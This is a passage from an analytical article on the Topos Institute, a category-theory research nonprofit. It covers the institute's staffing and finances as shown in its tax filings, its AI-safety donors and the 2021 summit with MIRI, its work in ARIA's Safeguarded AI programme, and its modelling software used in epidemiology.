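According to the Idealist profile, the first employees arrived "in January 2020", but Topos Institute states in its first return that it "had no employees" in the year to 30 September 2020.

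Topos Institute's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the following year reports two employees in calendar 2020. If the institute had none through September, both must have started between October and December.

The two employees probably earned little from Topos in 2020, judging by Spivak's reported pay of $500 for that calendar year. Fong's was zero. The same return lists each of them at an average of 40 hours a week, but that average covers a year that ran until September 2021, so it does not show that either worked full time for Topos in 2020. The number of independent board members also fell from three to two, which fits Spivak's first pay, since a director who becomes an employee no longer counts as independent. The second employee is not named.

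The filings are the better evidence, because an outside accountant prepared them and an officer has to sign such returns under penalty of perjury. According to the undated profile, the Berkeley headquarters will open "over the next few months". Since the office opened in June 2021, Topos probably wrote the profile early that year, and "January 2020" is most likely a mistake for January 2021. That would match Spivak's description of 2021 as his first year "fully employed" at Topos. Tanski remembers the institute at the start of that year as a virtual organisation that relied on video calls and "a cadre of committed volunteers".

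## Staff, money and growth from 2021

Topos opened on 1 January 2021, while still meeting online. Fong recalls in Topos Institute's recollections of 2021 that he, Spivak, Tanski and three researchers (Evan Patterson, Valeria de Paiva and Tim Hosgood) celebrated by agreeing to hold a short meeting every two weeks. Visitors filled the new Berkeley office that summer, until everyone went home because of the Delta variant of the coronavirus. People were back by December, when Tanski called the office overcrowded.

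The Oxford office developed more slowly. The institute listed a satellite office there among its achievements in spring 2021, but Toby Smithe, the researcher who began the year in Oxford, was in Glasgow by the end of it. In September 2022, the institute was still hoping to turn its Oxford space into an active research centre.

### The first researchers

In its spring 2021 report, the Topos Institute counted six "PhD researchers", although Smithe was still finishing his doctorate. Fong was one of the six, but he spent much of his time running the institute.

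Spivak led a programme on "connected intelligence", the kind that arises when many parts interact, such as neurons in a brain or people in a society. Its main tool is the polynomial functor, which can describe a system whose way of interacting with its surroundings changes. For example, an eye might distinguish three scenes when open and receive only darkness when shut. The polynomial y³ + y describes this eye, with one term for each position and an exponent that gives the number of different inputs the eye can receive in that position. Spivak and Hosgood used such polynomials to treat artificial neural networks and other interacting systems in one framework. Spivak also used them to describe aggregation in databases, such as adding up salaries by department, after 12 years of work on the problem.

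Smithe studied active inference, a neuroscience theory that perception and action are ways of reducing the gap between what a brain predicts and what it senses. De Paiva, a logician who had worked in industry and universities, wanted to build a search tool for mathematical papers. She had partners at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology but was still looking for money in spring 2021. Patterson led the work on AlgebraicJulia, which lets scientists build a large model by joining smaller ones, and was testing it on models of COVID-19.

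### From three people to nineteen

Fong wrote in the annual report in September 2022 that Topos had grown from three people to ten. He did not name the three, but he may have counted only those on the payroll, since six people had celebrated the opening. The same report lists twelve staff, including Tanski, and eight visiting researchers.

Shaowei Lin took over as director of research in June 2023. Topos Institute's *Welcoming our new Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023) announced that Spivak would become a senior scientist and institute fellow to concentrate on his own programme and on finding support for Topos. He had just won a $1.8 million grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

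The Topos Institute reported 19 employees for calendar 2023, its most recent headcount, in its tax return for the year to 30 September 2024. That figure includes everyone who was on the payroll at any point in 2023, so fewer people probably worked there on a given day.

In 2022, Fong hoped to double the staff within a year, but Topos probably took at least two. Nineteen staff would be nearly double a starting point of ten, but the payroll grew more slowly. Topos spent about $654,000 on pay in fiscal 2022, $942,000 in 2023 and $1.26 million in 2024, according to filings that ProPublica republishes in its database of US nonprofits. Pay rose 44% in the first year and 92% over two years, and part of the increase went to raises.

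### Revenue and money raised

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $938,060 | $671,858 | $435,274 |
| 2022 | $1,449,330 | $1,131,868 | $752,736 |
| 2023 | $1,973,631 | $1,700,639 | $1,025,729 |
| 2024 | $1,830,535 | $1,901,519 | $954,745 |

In fiscal 2024, Topos spent more than it took in for the first time. Its net assets at the end of that year would have covered about six months of spending. Three quarters of its expenses went on staff. By purpose, about two thirds of expenses went on programmes, up from 12% in the year before it had employees. In March 2026, ProPublica had no return for fiscal 2025. This delay was normal, as Topos's accountant had signed the previous return more than nine months after the fiscal year ended.

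Topos announced in spring 2021 that it had raised $1.6 million, including about $947,000 in grants and contracts and $609,000 from foundations. By September 2022 it reported a total of over $5 million, about 65% from competitive research grants, mostly federal, and 35% from private donors. However, its tax returns for fiscal 2020 to 2022 show combined revenue of only $2.6 million.

The two measures differ because "money raised" includes awards that Topos has won but not yet earned. Research grants often run for several years, and if a grant is conditional on the work, US accounting rules generally require the recipient to record it as revenue as the work proceeds. If Topos had recorded all of Spivak's $1.8 million grant in fiscal 2023, for example, only about $174,000 of that year's revenue would have come from anything else.

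In 2022, Topos also set out to raise $10 million over three years, so that it could grow "guided only by our long-term vision and mission". It reported revenue of $3.8 million for the first two of those years. Reaching $10 million would have taken $6.2 million in the third, more than three times the revenue of its best year. Multi-year awards and the income of Topos Research UK, a separate British body that the US returns do not cover, could narrow the gap, but they would have to amount to millions to close it. When FreakTakes asked Fong in a 2025 interview what he would do with a large unrestricted sum, he said he would love to have "say $10 million", which suggests that at least the flexible money had not arrived.

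### Donors concerned about AI

Two of the institute's earliest large donors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much research on the dangers of advanced AI, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. They gave through a process run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of recommenders estimates how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and the donors decide how much to rely on each recommender.

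The fund published Tallinn's first grant to Topos in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), and later grants in its announcements for the second halves of 2020 and 2021, and for 2024. The 2023 figure comes from a copy of the fund's list in Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026).

| Round | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Tallinn | $150,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn | $151,000 |
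| Second half of 2020 | McCaleb | $144,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn | $450,000 |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn | $69,000 |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $213,000 |

These are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may not result in grants. They total about $1.18 million, including $1.03 million from Tallinn. If the 2019 grant arrived within the institute's first fiscal year, it provided well over half of that year's revenue. The fund labelled both 2020 grants "conditional support" but did not give the conditions.

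The 2024 recommendation came entirely from a three-person panel on a "Freedom Track". The six-person main panel recommended nothing for Topos. Support for Topos among people who assess AI safety projects was therefore narrow that year. The main panel's members may still have seen some value in the work, since they were dividing limited money among many applicants, and the fund says its process favours projects that excite at least one recommender.

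### The May 2021 summit

Topos was also linked to AI safety through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the board member Edward Kmett worked. Conversations between researchers at MIRI and Topos led to an online summit, "Finding the Right Abstractions", which met for three hours a day on six days in May 2021. Spivak organised it with Andrew Critch, who had been one of the fund's recommenders in 2019, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. In *Cultivating Strategies*, the slides for his talk at the summit, Spivak (2021) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave $50,000.

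The organisers thought category theorists had tools for building abstractions that AI safety researchers lacked. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) calls this a "hammer and nail situation", since the safety researchers wanted better abstractions of intelligence, agency and optimisation.

Garrabrant's talk on finite factored sets showed what such an abstraction might look like. The usual mathematics of cause and effect starts from a fixed list of variables, whereas Garrabrant starts from a set of possible outcomes and asks how it can be split into independent factors. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and the results of the two coins together pick out exactly one, so the coins are factors. Whether the coins match is another way to sort the four outcomes, but it depends on both coins, while the first coin's result depends only on itself. In Garrabrant's sense,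 the first coin therefore comes before the match. This structure sometimes lets him prove from statistical data that one thing comes before another, without assuming in advance which variables matter.

The two groups had trouble talking to each other. Hirsh, who moved between conversations as the summit's official recorder, writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that a safety researcher would say that people need to control AI, and a category theorist would ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. In his own talk, Spivak similarly questioned the idea that agents maximise utility, because it assigns numbers to possibilities without explaining where the possibilities come from. He also told the audience that he did not want to control AI.

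Hirsh is a category theorist and says his sympathies were with that side, but in most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists questioned a concept without going on to offer tools for the problem. He still judged the summit very successful at introducing the communities to each other, and proposed a sequel, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of the ideas worked. Topos later held a five-day retreat on AI safety strategy, but its 2022 report describes this as a discussion of how its work could help, not as a test.

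### Safeguarded AI

Before the summit, participants could watch a recorded conversation between Tallinn and David Dalrymple about AI safety and category theory. Dalrymple, known as davidad, later launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The institute's most direct work on AI safety came through this programme.

Fong explained the idea to FreakTakes with the example of the British power grid. An AI system might run the grid more efficiently, but a mistake could cut off power to the whole country. Engineers and other experts would first write a precise model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen. The AI would then propose a control system, with a proof that it meets the specification when acting on the modelled grid. A computer can check such a proof even if nobody understands how the AI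 found it. Fong calls the result "almost guarantees". The proof applies to the real grid only to the extent that the model is accurate.

The models need a mathematical language that can cover many kinds of system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on the theory of this language. David Jaz Myers, who had reviewed the founders' textbook and been a visiting researcher in Berkeley, leads one of them at Topos Research UK. His project uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrows. One kind can describe how systems connect, and the other how the behaviour of one system corresponds to that of another.

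While this work was under way, ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop specialised AI systems, and moved the programme's demonstrations from areas such as energy and clinical trials to cybersecurity. It said it did so because general-purpose AI had improved faster than it had expected. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. According to ARIA's updated account of the programme, contracts, funding and objectives stayed the same for the mathematical tools, to which Topos contributes. By November 2026 ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The change probably helped Topos, since ARIA now wants a broader set of tools, but their developers will have to show that they work on software security, not on the climate and engineering problems that Fong usually describes.

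### Contracts and software

Fong told FreakTakes that Topos had worked on only ten contracts by 2025. Typically, a programme manager who knows the institute's papers asks for a proof of concept in a field such as epidemiology. Topos studies the field, often with specialists, and builds software for it using libraries it maintains for all its projects.

Donors had given about a third of the institute's funding without tying it to a project. Fong says this money let Topos experiment with how to organise itself. He also estimates that at least half the money from early contracts with DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, paid for work that Topos would have done anyway. He wants that share to be as close to 100% as possible.

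This fits poorly with his other argument for contracts, that partners with urgent problems keep the researchers from drifting into theory for its own sake. A contract that paid only for work Topos had already planned would do little to correct the plan. Some tension with partners is probably unavoidable. Fong says that a few collaborations floundered because the scientists wanted tools designed for their own field, while Topos wanted tools that work across many.

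CatColab is the institute's attempt at such a general tool. It is a website where several people can build a model together in a modelling language suited to their subject, while the software tracks the model's formal structure. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) describes it as an early alpha version and as the institute's first technology for ordinary users. Topos still planned to let users join existing models into a new one, check a design against its requirements, and edit a database's schema and data side by side. The last feature would bring Spivak's 2010 work to people who know no category theory.

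The same post advertised for the institute's first two full-time software engineers, more than four years after it opened. Until then, research scientists and research software engineers had written its software, and Topos acknowledged that much of its work had been basic research and prototypes. So in 2025 there was little evidence for Fong's argument that an independent institute can maintain technology better than a university. By late 2026, Topos Institute's *Jobs* listed more programming openings, for research software engineers in Oxford and Berkeley.

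### Who uses it?

Epidemiology is the best test so far because Topos and its collaborators have worked on it since 2021. Nathaniel Osgood, a computer scientist who helped with Canada's pandemic response, was frustrated that existing software did not let experts from different fields combine what they knew. He developed StockFlow, part of AlgebraicJulia, with Baez, Patterson and others. Modellers draw boxes for groups of people, such as the infected, and arrows for the flows between them, and the software turns the drawing into equations.

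Suppose one team's model has 30 people a day becoming infected and 20 recovering, while another team's has 5 infected people a day entering hospital. Joining the models at the "infected" box combines the flows, so the number of infected people outside hospital rises by 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 a day. Neither team has to rewrite its model. The software also keeps track of what each number refers to. Baez told Wolchover that in ordinary code a "35" could be dollars, people or doses of a drug, which makes mistakes easier to make.

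In 2022, Topos reported that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation was piloting another of its methods for malaria models, and that researchers at California's public health department were interested in AlgebraicJulia. A summer school had taught the software to 20 epidemiologists. In March 2026, Wolchover wrote that StockFlow "has yet to spread among epidemiologists". Osgood was teaching it to his students, hoping the next generation would take it up. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at Edinburgh, told her that it was "genuinely something that could be used".

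Climate science has been harder still. Baez and others told Wolchover that category theorists have no real foothold there, partly because existing climate models work well enough even though modellers have patched them together loosely. The mathematicians reply that a more rigorous structure would make the models stronger and easier to update, and that the need for it will grow as systems become more connected and AI takes on more of the work. This is plausible, but the people making the argument in her column are mostly category theorists, and two of them, Matteo Capucci and Amar Hadzihasanovic, have ARIA funding. Osgood, the one epidemiological modeller she mentions, helped to build the software. The evidence would be better if epidemiologists or climate scientists with no ties to the developers chose these tools and kept using them.
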